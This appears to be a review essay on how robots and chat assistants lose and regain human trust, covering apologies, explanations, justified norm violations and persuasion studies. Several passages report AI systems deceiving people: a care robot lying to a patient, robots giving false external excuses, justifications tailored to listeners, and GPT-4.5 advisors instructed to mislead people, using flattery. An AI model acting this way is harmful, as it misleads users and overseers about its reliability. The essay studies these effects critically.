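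A longer questionnaire, completed before and after the game, provides weaker evidence that giving a reason helps. Webb and colleagues report that scores fell significantly after the curt message but not after the reason. However, the two drops were nearly the same size, at 6.4 and 5.8 points out of 100 respectively.

The robot in the fire and the partner who took the quick route both put something ahead of the person they were working with. The robot did it to rescue someone, and the partner did it to save time. The two experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but together they suggest that what people think of the reason matters more than whether the robot acted deliberately. (Robots that appeal to a moral rule are a case of their own.)

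Explanations also change whom or what people blame. According to attribution theory, the psychological study of how people assign causes to events, people can revise their first judgement of a bad outcome as new information comes in. *How Terminology Affects Users' Responses to System Failures* applies this idea to machines. Webb and colleagues describe an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot departed from a person's directions and then gave one of several reasons. Blaming outside circumstances repaired trust best, and blaming the robot's own integrity repaired it worst. Kox and colleagues (2021) cite another study in which a machine-like agent repaired trust better by blaming something external, while a human-like agent did so by blaming itself.

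If people respond best to explanations that blame outside causes, manufacturers have a reason to program robots to give such explanations even when they are false. An outside cause should reassure people only if it is real and unlikely to recur, as with the smudge on the lens.

### When repair stops working

In *Three Strikes and you are out!* (Esterwood and Robert, 2023), 240 people worked with a robot that made three mistakes and followed them with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. None of these messages fully restored how trustworthy people thought the robot was, and denials were the least effective.

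In a University of Michigan press release, Robert described three violations as a possible limit beyond which trust can't be fully restored. The number may come from the design, since an experiment with three errors can't show whether the third marked a limit or just lowered trust further. Webb and colleagues add that the errors may have come too close together for trust to recover between them.

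Promises are especially risky when a robot repeats its errors. *WSM-Aware HRI* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which verbal repair became less effective after repeated violations, and a robot that broke a promise lost more trust than one that had offered a simpler repair.

Whether people are right to stop listening after three errors depends on what else they have seen. The agent in the evacuation example is right 90% of the time when sound and 40% of the time when it has a lasting fault, and it is worth relying on as long as the chance of a fault is below 40%. Suppose that one agent in twenty has the fault from the start. A faulty agent is six times as likely to make an error as a sound one (60% against 10%), so each error multiplies the odds of a fault by 6. Each success multiplies them by 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

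| What the person has seen | Chance that the agent is faulty |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 5% |
| One error | 24% |
| Two errors in a row | 65% |
| Three errors in a row | 92% |
| Three errors and seven successes | 4% |

It is sensible to give up on an agent after two errors in a row, but not after three errors in ten tasks, at least if the agent must be either usually right or usually wrong. An agent that is usually wrong is very unlikely to succeed at seven tasks out of ten.

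An apology doesn't change these numbers if a faulty agent is just as likely to apologise as a working one. Learning that someone has replaced the broken sensor does change them, because it is evidence about whether the fault is still there.

Esterwood similarly concludes that a robot should master a task before it tries to win back anyone's trust. But he also says, in the University of Michigan School of Information's version of the release, that people who have given up on a robot may never find out that it has improved. Robert adds that workers may start to work around the robot, which could hurt their performance and eventually lead to them losing their jobs. The harm done by trust that stays too low is the best reason to want trust repair to work.

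### When to apologise

The evidence on timing is confusing, partly because researchers describe it differently. Kox and colleagues (2021) cite an experiment in which an apology helped if it came when people next had to decide whether to trust the robot, but not if it came straight after the robot's error. Webb and colleagues cite work by Robinette and colleagues on a simulated evacuation, apparently the same experiment, as showing that trust repair worked better during the trust violation than after it. Partly for that reason, Webb and colleagues gave their own explanation at the moment of refusal. The two accounts agree only if "during" means during the emergency, when people had to choose whether to follow the robot.

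However, *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming* (Webb and Hunt, 2026) summarises a 2022 review by Esterwood and Robert as finding that apologies tend to work better soon after a trust violation and lose their effect with time.

Kox and colleagues thought their military game contradicted the finding that waiting to apologise works better, since their robot apologised almost at once and trust recovered. But the apology also came just before the robot's next piece of advice, so the result fits both apologising immediately and waiting until just before the next decision. To test which timing works better, researchers would need a long gap between the error and the next decision, giving some people the message at the start of the gap and the rest at the end.

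*A Review on Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2021) concludes that promises, apologies and extra information can repair trust if the timing is right. This is hard to dispute but too general to guide a designer.

A robot's messages may be most persuasive just before a person makes a decision, but that may not be the best time to inform them, because they then have the least chance to check what the robot says. Someone who hears about the smudged lens an hour before the next delivery can go and look at it, while someone who hears about it in a smoky corridor has to take the robot's word for it.

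### Stored good will and lowering trust on purpose

Most of these experiments last less than an hour. De Visser and colleagues proposed a theory of longer working relationships in 2020, and *Mutually Adaptive Trust Calibration in Human-AI Teams* (de Visser, Momen and colleagues, 2023) sets it out again. The theory's central idea is relationship equity, the running total of the good and bad effects team members have had on each other, through social and emotional acts as well as work. Helpful acts raise the total and failures lower it. A team with a high total can rely on informal understandings, while one with a low total prefers explicit agreements.

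Two processes keep trust in line with what each member deserves. In passive calibration, each member predicts how the other will behave, weighs the risk, decides how much to trust, and corrects the prediction if it turns out wrong. In active calibration, a member who is aware of this process tries to influence it, either by repairing trust that is too low or by dampening trust that is too high, for example by warning that a task may be beyond the robot's abilities.

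The theory's most useful contribution is treating dampening trust as just as important as repairing it, because few experiments on apologies test whether trust was already too high. A robot that has just made one successful delivery and shown a glad face has gained 11 points of trust. Someone who then relies on it more heavily might need a warning more than a later apology.

Lowering trust has side effects, however. De Visser and colleagues describe an experiment in which people supervised four uncrewed aircraft, one of which was right only 70% of the time. When told this, participants checked the faulty aircraft more, as they should, but they also checked the three perfect ones more than people did when all four were perfect. Distrust of one machine had spread to the others, which de Visser and colleagues call the system-wide trust effect. They report that training and information together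 gave the best results.

The weakness of the bank account is that good will can come from things other than good performance. When it builds up through deliveries that arrive, a large balance is a track record, and someone who forgives an occasional error because of it is reasoning much as in the table of odds above. But a robot that performs badly can also build up a large balance through pleasant remarks and sad faces, and people then take longer to notice its poor performance. De Visser and colleagues assume team members who are "benevolent and sincere". They also allow that active calibration can hamper the process as well as help it, as it would with a robot whose makers mainly want people to keep using it.

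### Apologies from a robot that hasn't improved

The main objection to trust repair is that an apology can restore trust whether or not the robot has become more reliable. The robot in the military game was no better at recognising enemies after it apologised, and the researchers had written the message in advance. If the same apology wins back as much trust for a robot with a failing sensor as for one with a new sensor, people will misjudge at least one of them.

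Kox and colleagues accept much of this. They warn in their 2022 paper that people may base their trust on qualities they attribute to the agent, such as remorse, rather than on experience with it, and that such trust may be misplaced. They don't treat maximising trust as a goal in itself, and they recommend apologies when people trust an agent too little. This is reasonable, since people sometimes abandon a useful machine after one error. But someone has to know that trust has fallen too far, and a robot that missed an enemy because it can't recognise borrowed weapons is poorly placed to judge that.

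A robot can also make amends with more than words. In experiments on cooperation between people, substantive amends rebuilt cooperation better than explanations alone. A robot has no money of its own to pay compensation, but it can redo the task or accept closer checking until it has a run of successes. Unlike an apology, those successes are also evidence that the robot is reliable.

Webb and Hunt's proposal, from July 2026, goes furthest in this direction. They argue that a team needs only enough trust for the task at hand, an aim they call satisficing trust, and doesn't have to restore trust to its old level or to any fixed level. The amount needed changes even if the robot does nothing wrong, because the same robot may be mapping an empty building one minute and flying near civilians the next.

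When trust falls short of what a task requires, the team can raise it through explanations or successful work, or lower the trust the task needs by giving a person more control. For example, a person would take closer control of an unreliable drone near civilians, while a slow rover in an empty building could carry on alone. If people trust a robot more than its abilities justify, the robot or a teammate should reduce that trust. Webb and Hunt want teams to write down before a mission which conditions will trigger a change of control and who will be responsible for what.

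They also count behaviour as a way to repair trust. They had earlier run an experiment in which 22 people searched a large room with two robots, and some said a robot that stayed close felt like part of the team. But when the researchers cut communications, a robot that stood nearby without responding only made people more frustrated. One participant said that no trust remained once it had been broken.

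Handing people control answers the objection better than any message could, because it protects them even if their trust is misplaced. A person steering the drone is no longer exposed to its steering mistakes. But steering takes attention, and a firefighter with a hose in both hands may have none to spare.

Webb and Hunt compare the trust that people have with the trust that the mission needs. This leaves a gap in their proposal, because a mission can need more trust than the robot deserves. Suppose a task needs a robot that is right 90% of the time, but the robot is right only 70% of the time and the crew trusts it accordingly. The crew's trust is correct, even though it is less than the mission needs. Raising it would be a mistake, and the right response is to take over control or drop the task. The framework allows for this, but whether a team chooses it depends on someone knowing how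 reliable the robot is.

Webb and Hunt propose that the robot estimate people's trust from their behaviour and start repairing trust when the estimate falls. Their signs of falling trust include watching the robot more closely and overriding it more often. People may do this because they have lost confidence without good reason, or because they have noticed that the robot is getting worse. Reassurance from the robot would help in the first case, but in the second it would discourage them from supervising it properly.

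## Robots that justify breaking a norm

An apology suits a robot whose sensor missed an explosive better than one that broke a rule while doing exactly what its makers intended. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* (Rosero, Dula and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that does the chores for Maria, an elderly woman with late-stage Alzheimer's disease. Maria asks it when her husband, Steven, will be home. He died about three years ago, but her illness keeps her from remembering it. Reminding her may bring back painful memories. If the robot ignores the question, she will probably ask again, and it can't consult her doctor every time. It tells her that Steven will be home soon.

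A social norm is a rule that enough people in a community follow and demand that others follow. The robot breaks a norm whatever it does, because its options are to hurt Maria, who is vulnerable, lie to her or ignore her. Rosero and colleagues call honesty the standing norm in this case, the norm that usually governs behaviour. Protecting Maria is a superseding norm if it is important enough to override honesty.

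### Explaining the lie and justifying it

Suppose Maria's daughter overhears and asks the robot why it lied. It could explain the lie by saying, "I told her he'd be home soon because otherwise she would have kept asking," or justify it by saying, "I told her he'd be home soon because sparing her fresh grief matters more than telling her the truth."

An explanation gives the reason the agent acted. The daughter can understand it completely and still not know whether the robot was right to lie. A justification also names the norm or value that the act upheld, which she can accept or reject. The messages that robots add to their apologies after errors of competence, such as the one about the smudged lens, are explanations. They give a cause, which is enough because such errors don't need a moral defense.

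Rosero and colleagues had 498 people each read one of three stories and rate the robot's behaviour. One story was Maria's. In another, a cleaning robot in a holiday rental filmed the guest without telling them. In the third, a shop robot that could not feel anything complained of feeling sore while it helped a colleague, Anita, carry a couch. Anita told it to stop and asked another worker to take over.

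| What the robot did | Approval, −100 to 100 | Deceptiveness, 0 to 100 | Offered a common justification | Said nothing could justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lied to Maria | 22.7 | 62.4 | 58% | 6% |
| Filmed the guest | −74.6 | 78.3 | 24% | 36% |
| Complained of soreness | −39.3 | 60.4 | 27% | 23% |

People found the lie to Maria and the complaint about the couch similarly deceptive, but their approval of the lie to Maria was 62 points higher. When Rosero and colleagues asked how they would justify the robot's behavior, most people who had read about Maria mentioned preventing harm or sparing her feelings. People seem able to forgive a deception when they can name a norm it served.

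That reading needs some caution because each kind of deception appeared in only one story. The lie was meant to help the person who heard it, while the complaint left another worker carrying the couch, and this difference alone might explain the gap. Approval ratings for Maria's robot also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points, so many participants must have disapproved of the lie.

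### Three experiments on justifications

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement*, by Rosero and colleagues, reports three experiments, with 3,596 participants in all, on robots that account for violating one norm in favour of another. The participants came up with the justifications themselves. Justifications did more than mere explanations to reduce moral disapproval of the robot and restore its perceived trustworthiness. The researchers replicated and generalised this result, which held even when the robot's choice directly contradicted the participant's own moral view.

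People can think a robot chose wrongly and still trust it more after hearing why. The researchers conclude that people blame the robot for the particular violation but also appreciate its general competence to make trustworthy decisions. These are the two normative judgements that the parole examiner had to keep apart, and they can differ without being inconsistent.

Suppose Maria's daughter believes that nobody should ever lie to her mother. Before the robot justifies its lie, she knows only that it is willing to deceive Maria, perhaps because of a fault or because its makers didn't care. The robot then explains that it considered honesty and that it lies to prevent grief. If that is true, she can expect honest answers from it about the gas bill. She still objects to the lie, but she has a better idea of when the robot will lie, so a modest rise in trust is reasonable.

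The three experiments averaged about 1,200 people each, enough to detect even a small difference reliably. Their agreement is therefore good evidence that the effect exists, but much weaker evidence that it is large.

The scouting mission that Kox and colleagues ran fits less neatly. The partner said it had taken the quickest route because time was short, and the students then saw it as even less benevolent. This may be because the students themselves had nearly walked into the explosion, whereas the justification experiments asked observers for their judgement. People may be harder to persuade when the broken norm was protecting them. Also, "we were losing time" is barely a justification, because the partner mentioned a goal without explaining why it should outweigh somebody's safety.

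*Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* is a more direct challenge. In this study, a robot explained its morally ambiguous behaviour in one of five ways: as advancing itself, advancing others, or doing what is good, logical or normal. Appeals to what is good or normal come close to justifications. When people watched the robot on video, the explanation it gave made no significant difference to their moral judgements or their trust. When the robot was in the room, the effects were still limited. People held it less responsible if it appealed to what is normal after behaviour that involved liberty or oppression, and people whose own explanation of the behaviour differed from the robot's preferred to keep further away from it.

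Ambiguous behaviour may provoke less disapproval in the first place, leaving less for a justification to remove. Researchers could test this by giving the same justifications for a mild violation and a serious one.

### Robots that hold back

People don't always expect the same conduct from robots as from humans, so a robot may have to justify a choice that a human would not. Kox and colleagues describe a study of the trolley dilemma, in which a runaway trolley is heading for several people and a bystander can use a lever to switch it to another line, where fewer would die. Participants blamed humans for pulling the lever and robots for not pulling it. In *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021) found that people in both the United States and Japan placed greater blame on robots that fail to intervene in moral dilemmas, although the norms they applied to robots differed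 somewhat between the two countries.

Kox and colleagues also report a conclusion by Hidalgo and colleagues that people judge humans mainly by their intentions and machines mainly by their results. If people judged machines only by results, a robot would gain little by naming the value it had tried to uphold. The three justification experiments count against this, but a justification may still help a robot less than it would help a person.

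### Measuring moral trust apart from performance trust

To find that people blame a robot's choice and still think well of its competence, researchers need a questionnaire that separates the two. Ullman and Malle (2019), in *MDMT*, give the instructions for one, the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust. People rate an agent on 16 words or phrases, in four groups of four:

- **Reliable:** reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent
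- **Capable:** capable, skilled, competent, meticulous
- **Sincere:** sincere, genuine, candid, authentic
- **Ethical:** ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity

The first two groups make up capacity trust, which later work calls performance trust, and the other two make up moral trust. Performance trust corresponds roughly to what Mayer and colleagues call ability. Moral trust in this version is mostly about integrity, with no item for good will. *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (Malle and Ullman, 2023) describes the second version, which has five groups and includes benevolence in moral trust. Despite its name, the questionnaire measures perceived trustworthiness, as its makers say. It does not measure willingness to be vulnerable or what people go on to do.

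People's judgements are probably coarser than the four groups suggest. In a test with 798 participants, researchers described robots whose behaviour improved or worsened on one of the four dimensions. The ratings changed as intended, but two dimensions fitted them best, one combining reliable and capable and the other combining ethical and sincere.

The two scores are useful for comparing kinds of failure. In *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021), researchers planned an experiment to test whether a moral violation and a performance failure of the same magnitude affect trust equally. A theft usually causes a larger loss than a fumble does, so comparing the two without matching their magnitude would mix up the effect of the loss's size with the effect of its cause. In 2024, Khavas, Kotturu and colleagues reported in *Do humans trust robots that violate moral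 trust?* that a moral violation damaged trust more severely than a performance violation with the same consequences.

In *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found a matching split in the laboratory. Integrity breaches lowered moral trust more, while competence failures affected performance trust. After either kind of failure, a denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* compared apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence, and favoured compensation. Neither experiment included a justification, so neither shows whether naming a norm would work better than compensating for the loss. For Maria's robot, it's hard to see what would count as compensation.

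Scores for moral trust can also reflect agreement. In *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors* (2021), people rated a human or a robot that had advised someone to act or not to act. On a scale from 0 to 7, moral trust averaged 4.4 for advisers who recommended acting and 3.8 for those who recommended doing nothing. Participants may have been rating the advice rather than the adviser. This is one reason the result on moral disagreement is interesting, because the robot in that case regained some trust from people who rejected its choice.

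It is still unclear how well the questionnaire separates the two kinds of trust. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires about robots, noted in the entry *Multidimensional Measure of Trust* (2024) that the paper on the second version reports no tests of reliability or validity and refers to Ullman's dissertation for much of the development work. Malle and Ullman agree that the measure needs further validation.

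### Reasons that people don't believe

People may accept a reason from a human but find the same reason absurd from a robot. Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *Plausible Explanations Reduce Phantom Cost Perception in HRI*, showed 292 Americans a picture of a stranger with a container of cookies. The stranger was either a person or Nao, a small humanoid robot. The stranger said the cookies were left over from eating with friends and offered the participant one. In half the cases, the stranger also offered two dollars for eating it.

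An offer like that makes people imagine hidden motives and risks, which Lebrun and colleagues call phantom costs. They suspected that the story added to these costs when a robot told it. Participants rated how plausible it was that the stranger had just eaten cookies with friends. On a seven-point scale, the average was 5.45 when the stranger was a person and 2.75 when it was a robot. Those who found the story less plausible suspected worse intentions, were less likely to eat the cookie and trusted the stranger less.

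The evidence that the implausible story caused the distrust is weaker. Lebrun and colleagues did not vary the story, and participants rated its plausibility after deciding about the cookie and judging the stranger's intentions, so people who were already suspicious may have rated it as less plausible. Participants also found the robot's story much harder to believe than the human's, but they gave the robot about as much moral trust and more performance trust.

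Lebrun and colleagues had expected plausibility to affect moral trust more than performance trust, but it affected both equally. Answers to the eight items they took from the second version of the questionnaire were also highly correlated, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.955, where 1 would mean perfect correlation. People who know nothing about a stranger except one odd offer probably form a single impression, good or bad, and answer all eight items based on it. They may need a richer encounter before they rate the two kinds of trust differently.

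The story about leftover cookies counts as an explanation here because it mentions no norm, but its lesson probably still applies. If Maria's robot says that it couldn't bear to see her cry, most people won't believe that it has that feeling. The daughter can believe the robot if it says that its care plan puts Maria's comfort above accuracy when Maria asks about Steven, and she can ask to see the plan.

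Giving no reason at all also has a drawback. In an experiment published in 2026, people put moral questions to Delphi, an AI system trained to answer them, through either a humanlike robot or a website. Participants rated both versions highly for moral competence and found them trustworthy, but both fell short by giving no justifications, and participants were hesitant about relying on such systems in future. The experiment did not include a version of Delphi that gave reasons, so it can't show that reasons would have removed the hesitation. The hesitation makes sense, though, because without reasons a person can only check whether a moral answer agrees with their own, which doesn't help someone who is unsure.

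### Whether the stated reason was the real one

People blame a robot less when they accept a justification for what it did, and they can accept a false one. Justifications are also easy to invent. The story about the guest in the holiday rental gave no reason for the filming, but it mentioned a string of robberies in the area, and 23 participants suggested that the robot was recording for security. Another 15 suggested that the owner wanted to check the cleaning. These people were filling in a five-minute survey for a small payment, and they were defending a robot that most participants strongly disapproved of. A manufacturer with a legal department could produce a more convincing justification.

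Many participants also blamed the people behind the robot. Of the 161 who read that story, 111 said that the owner or manager of the property had engaged in deception. A robot that defends the filming as if the purpose were its own ("I record to keep guests safe") would draw attention away from the person whose purposes matter. Rosero and colleagues compare the case with a real one, in which iRobot's test vacuum cleaners took sensitive pictures of people at home, including one on the toilet, and the pictures ended up in social media groups. The company said in its defence that these people had consented in their user agreements, which was apparently true but satisfied few people.

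Some philosophers of AI argue that the robot's real reason doesn't matter so much. They distinguish motivating reasons, which actually led the agent to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the act whether or not they motivated anyone. Explaining a decision requires motivating reasons, but justifying it requires only normative ones. On this view, people can trust a system whose decisions are justifiable even if nobody can explain how it reached them.

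This is right about the act. If sparing Maria's grief is a good enough reason to lie to her, the lie was permissible whatever went on inside the robot. But it is wrong about the robot. Suppose two care robots both tell Maria that Steven will be home soon. One aims to spare her grief. The other gives whichever answer is least likely to make her ask again, so that it can get back to the laundry. Both could offer the daughter the same justification, and it would defend that one lie equally well. Then Maria, who hasn't eaten since morning, asks for the fourth time whether she has had lunch. The first robot says no and makes her a sandwich, while the second says yes so that she will stop asking.

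A justification that leaves out the real reason can still help the daughter judge the lie, but it misleads her about whether to leave her mother with the robot.

The example also suggests two ways to test whether a robot's justification is its real reason or one chosen to please the listener. Testers can change the circumstances that the justification mentions and see whether the robot's behaviour changes too. If it lies only to prevent grief, it should stop lying when the truth would cause no grief. Testers can also keep the act the same and change the listener. If the robot tells a strict daughter that the doctor ordered the lie and an easygoing son that it lied out of kindness, it has tailored at least one of those explanations to the listener.

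Checking a single justification against a single case is not enough. Researchers built a program to defend an automated decision system. Even when the system discriminated on purpose, the program gave most of the people affected a justification they could verify, as long as they could not compare their cases with one another. Each justification held up on its own, so only the pattern across cases could reveal the discrimination.

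A safer design draws the justification from the same process that made the choice. Some planning programs work under explicit ethical principles. When a user asks why the robot did one thing and not another, the program makes a second plan that includes the alternative and shows how the two differ ethically. In a user study, the program's explanations helped people understand the robot's moral reasoning, and the comparisons helped more in some circumstances. The principles restrict which plans the program can produce, so the reasons it gives did shape the choice. If a neural network picks an action and then writes a justification, that justification may not reflect what led to the choice, so people have to check it against the network's records, as with coding agents.

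Maria's daughter will hear only a few of the robot's answers, and Maria won't remember them. The robot's supplier can check thousands of conversations to see how often the robot lied when the truth would not have caused anyone grief, although the supplier also has the most to lose from what it finds.

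## Chat assistants that give consistently right or wrong advice

Unlike Maria's daughter, people who use a chat assistant every day may get thousands of answers from it, enough for a long track record. But an answer adds to that record only if the person finds out whether it was right, and people mostly ask about things they don't already know. A chat assistant runs on a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text how to write more of it. People can always see how its answers are worded, but it can write a clear, confident paragraph in support of a wrong answer as well as a right one.

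### Five conversations with an advisor

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues describe four experiments on how people respond to an assistant's record. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, choosing between two answers and rating their confidence. One question asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day would be half as big as on day 10. The answer is day 9. People got about half the questions right, no better than guessing.

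Each participant then discussed five of the questions with "an advisor" in a chat window. In the first three experiments, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to lie. On the first four questions it was always right, right half the time or never right, depending on the participant's group. Some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not.

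On the fifth question, the advisor always disagreed with the participant, regardless of how accurate its earlier advice had been, and the researchers counted how many people switched to its answer. In the first two experiments, the participant had been unsure about this question, and the advisor's answer was right half the time. In the third, it was the question the participant had been most confident about and had answered correctly, so the advisor always gave a wrong answer.

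| Share who adopted the advisor's answer to the fifth question | Advisor had been right four times | Right twice | Wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure participants, told the correct answers | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Unsure participants, not told | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Confident participants, told the correct answers | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| Confident participants, not told | 38% | not tested | 48% |

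Participants who learned the correct answers took the advisor's record into account. In the third experiment, 67% of them followed an advisor that had always been right and 21% followed one that had always been wrong. Among participants who didn't learn the answers, 38% followed the advisor that had always been right and 48% followed the one that had always been wrong. That gap is not statistically significant, so there is no clear evidence that the record mattered to them.

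Even with feedback, 61% of the unsure participants ended up agreeing with an advisor that had been wrong four times out of four. The questions had two possible answers, so its advice was a good reason to pick the other one. Some of these participants would have switched anyway, because the researchers estimate that people this unsure change their minds about 40% of the time by chance.

The 67% figure also shows that a good record makes an advisor's next error more persuasive, and no record can rule that error out. These people had correctly learned that the advisor was reliable, and it then talked them out of a correct answer they had been 95% sure of.

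People trusted the AI advisor a great deal from the start, and their reliance fell only when they learned that it had been wrong. In the fourth experiment, which used GPT-5 and gave everyone feedback, 83% of people who disagreed with the advisor on the first question switched to its answer. After four correct answers the figure was 90%, which was not a significant increase. A fairer comparison, which accounted for how often the advisor was arguing for the correct answer, did find an increase, from 74% to 90%.

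### Why people did not notice without the answers

The design made it hard to tell a good advisor from a bad one. The participant felt sure of their answers to the first four questions, but only two of those answers were correct. An advisor that was always right therefore agreed with the participant twice and disagreed twice, and so did an advisor that was always wrong.

Earlier researchers had found that people can sometimes judge an advisor without feedback, partly by trusting those who confidently agree with them. This method is only as reliable as people's own confident answers. Jones and colleagues deliberately removed this source of information, so people may judge advisors somewhat better outside the laboratory. The difference may be small, though, because 45% of the answers that participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

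The participants could still judge the advisor's arguments to some extent. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, people without feedback who disagreed with the advisor adopted 81% of its true answers but only 48% of its false ones. Although they doubted many of the false claims, they trusted the advisor on the fifth question as much as anyone else did. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

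Even this resistance depended on how confident participants were. Across all four experiments, when an AI advisor argued against an answer that participants had been 90% confident in, it was about 17 percentage points more persuasive if it was arguing for the truth. When participants had been only 50% confident, the difference was about one point. False arguments therefore worked about as well as true ones on people who were unsure, and people usually consult an assistant when they are unsure.

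People were also poor at working out why an advisor was wrong. The researchers had instructed it to mislead participants, but those who had learned that it was wrong four times in a row rated that explanation (5.9 out of 7) almost the same as the explanation that it had made mistakes (5.7). The first explanation concerns the advisor's integrity and the second its ability, and they call for different responses. People can work with an error-prone assistant by checking the hard cases, but one instructed to mislead them may do so on the easy ones too.

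### Bare answers, human advisors and flattery

To see how much the conversation contributed, the researchers gave some participants in the third experiment a static hint instead of a conversation. The hint was a single message from "the LLM Assistant" (LLM stands for large language model) that named the supposedly correct answer without arguing for it. On the fifth question, conversations persuaded 42% of people and hints persuaded 17%.

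Feedback had a similar effect on how often people followed hints and how often they followed advisors they had talked to. Among people who learned the correct answers, 25% followed a hint from a source that had always been right, and 6% followed one from a source that had always been wrong. The odds of following a hint were about five times as high after a good record as after a bad one. For an advisor people had talked to, they were nearly eight times as high, but the difference between the two effects was not significant. So people seem to learn whether a source is usually right or wrong in much the same way whether or not it can talk. Conversation makes advisors more persuasive, including those that give bad advice.

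However, conversation also gave people arguments to examine, and a confident person can spot a wrong step in an argument for a false answer. With hints, people resisted false answers no better than true ones, even on questions they had felt sure about. GPT-4.5 had such trouble arguing that the sourdough starter would reach half its size on day 5 that it gave up in 54% of those conversations.

In the fourth experiment, some participants talked to another participant instead of an AI. Across all the conversations, 83% of people with an AI advisor ended up with its answer, compared with 65% of those with a human advisor. Participants weren't told which kind of advisor they had, but 94% of those with an AI recognised it as one.

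The human advisors in this comparison were amateurs who had struggled with the same questions and often had to defend an answer they didn't believe. Their messages were about a quarter as long as the AI's. Even when they had the right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 5% for the AI. One defended a true answer by claiming that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

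A perfect record raised the AI advisor's success on the fifth question to 90%, from 55% for an AI advisor that had been right half the time. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, not a significant difference. Participants noticed that the helpful humans had been right more often, but didn't rate them as more reliable. Jones and colleagues think that poor explanations may have kept the humans from getting credit for their correct answers. If so, even when people have a track record to go on, wording affects how much weight they give it.

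The researchers used a language model to label the tactics in all 3,563 conversations, and flattery was the one most closely associated with success. When an AI advisor flattered the participant in its first message, the odds that the participant adopted its answer were about 2.5 times as high, even after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. But the study didn't assign flattery at random, so the advisors may have flattered people partly because they were already easy to persuade. Flattery also can't be essential, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive when it flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions.

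People who enjoy thinking hard about problems were somewhat harder to persuade, but people who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability were not.

The samples limit how far these results generalise. The participants in the first three experiments were psychology undergraduates at one American university, with an average age of about 21, and they received no extra pay for correct answers. The fourth experiment recruited American adults online, but all of them received feedback, so the finding that people don't adjust without feedback comes only from students. The conversations were also short, lasting about a minute on average in the first experiment, and took place in one sitting. Someone who uses an assistant for months might notice it contradicting itself. But an ordinary assistant is right most of the time, which makes its errors harder to notice than those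 of an advisor that is always wrong.

### Hedged answers

If people judge advice by its wording, developers could make the wording more informative, such as by having the assistant say when it is unsure. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues tested this with 404 people who answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional search engine. These were adapted from real answers by Microsoft's Copilot, and half were wrong. For some participants, half the answers opened with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

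| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal hedges on half the answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | not shown any | 74.2% |

First-person hedges made people agree with the AI less and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. In their comments, people who saw first-person hedges more often attributed the doubt to the AI's own limitations, while those who saw impersonal hedges more often attributed it to conflicting sources or a hard question, which may explain the difference.

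The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges were not a warranted cue. They helped because the AI was wrong half the time, so almost anything that made people more careful was useful. When the AI was wrong, a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, a gain of 8.4 points. When it was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%, a loss of 3 points. If people responded the same way to a better assistant, random hedges would help only if it was wrong more than about 26% of the time (3 ÷ (3 + 8.4)). For an assistant that is right 95% of the time, hedges would then help only if it hedged much more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

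The exact phrase an assistant uses to introduce an answer also affects how often people rely on it. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on answers introduced by "I'm not sure, maybe it's" 4% of the time, and on those introduced by "I'm sure it's" 88% of the time. The figure was 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% for "I'm pretty certain it's", although few speakers would expect them to differ so much. The percentages are all multiples of 4, so each phrase was probably tested on only about 25 judgements, and small differences mean little. But the difference between doubt and certainty is large enough to matter, and developers can change how often people rely on an answer by changing a few words.

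### What models know and what people think they know

Language models have an internal sign of which answers are likely to be wrong, which they need in order to hedge on those answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared this sign with what people infer from an assistant's words. They measured a model's confidence by the probability it assigned to its answer, which users don't normally see. The 301 participants read the question and the model's explanation and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o, all now old models.

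People generally thought the answers were more accurate than they were. Steyvers and colleagues use "calibration gap" to mean the difference between how well the model's confidence matches its real accuracy and how well people's confidence does. Their "discrimination gap" is the difference between how well the model and people distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Given one right answer and one wrong answer, the model's internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time, depending on the model. For people reading the explanations, the figure was about 59% to 60%, where guessing would give 50%.

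People were more confident in an answer with a long explanation than in the same answer with a short one, and least confident when they saw only a phrase such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." But the long explanations didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may encourage long explanations. Developers often train models on people's choices between two answers, and people tend to prefer detailed ones, so the models may learn to sound more convincing than their knowledge justifies.

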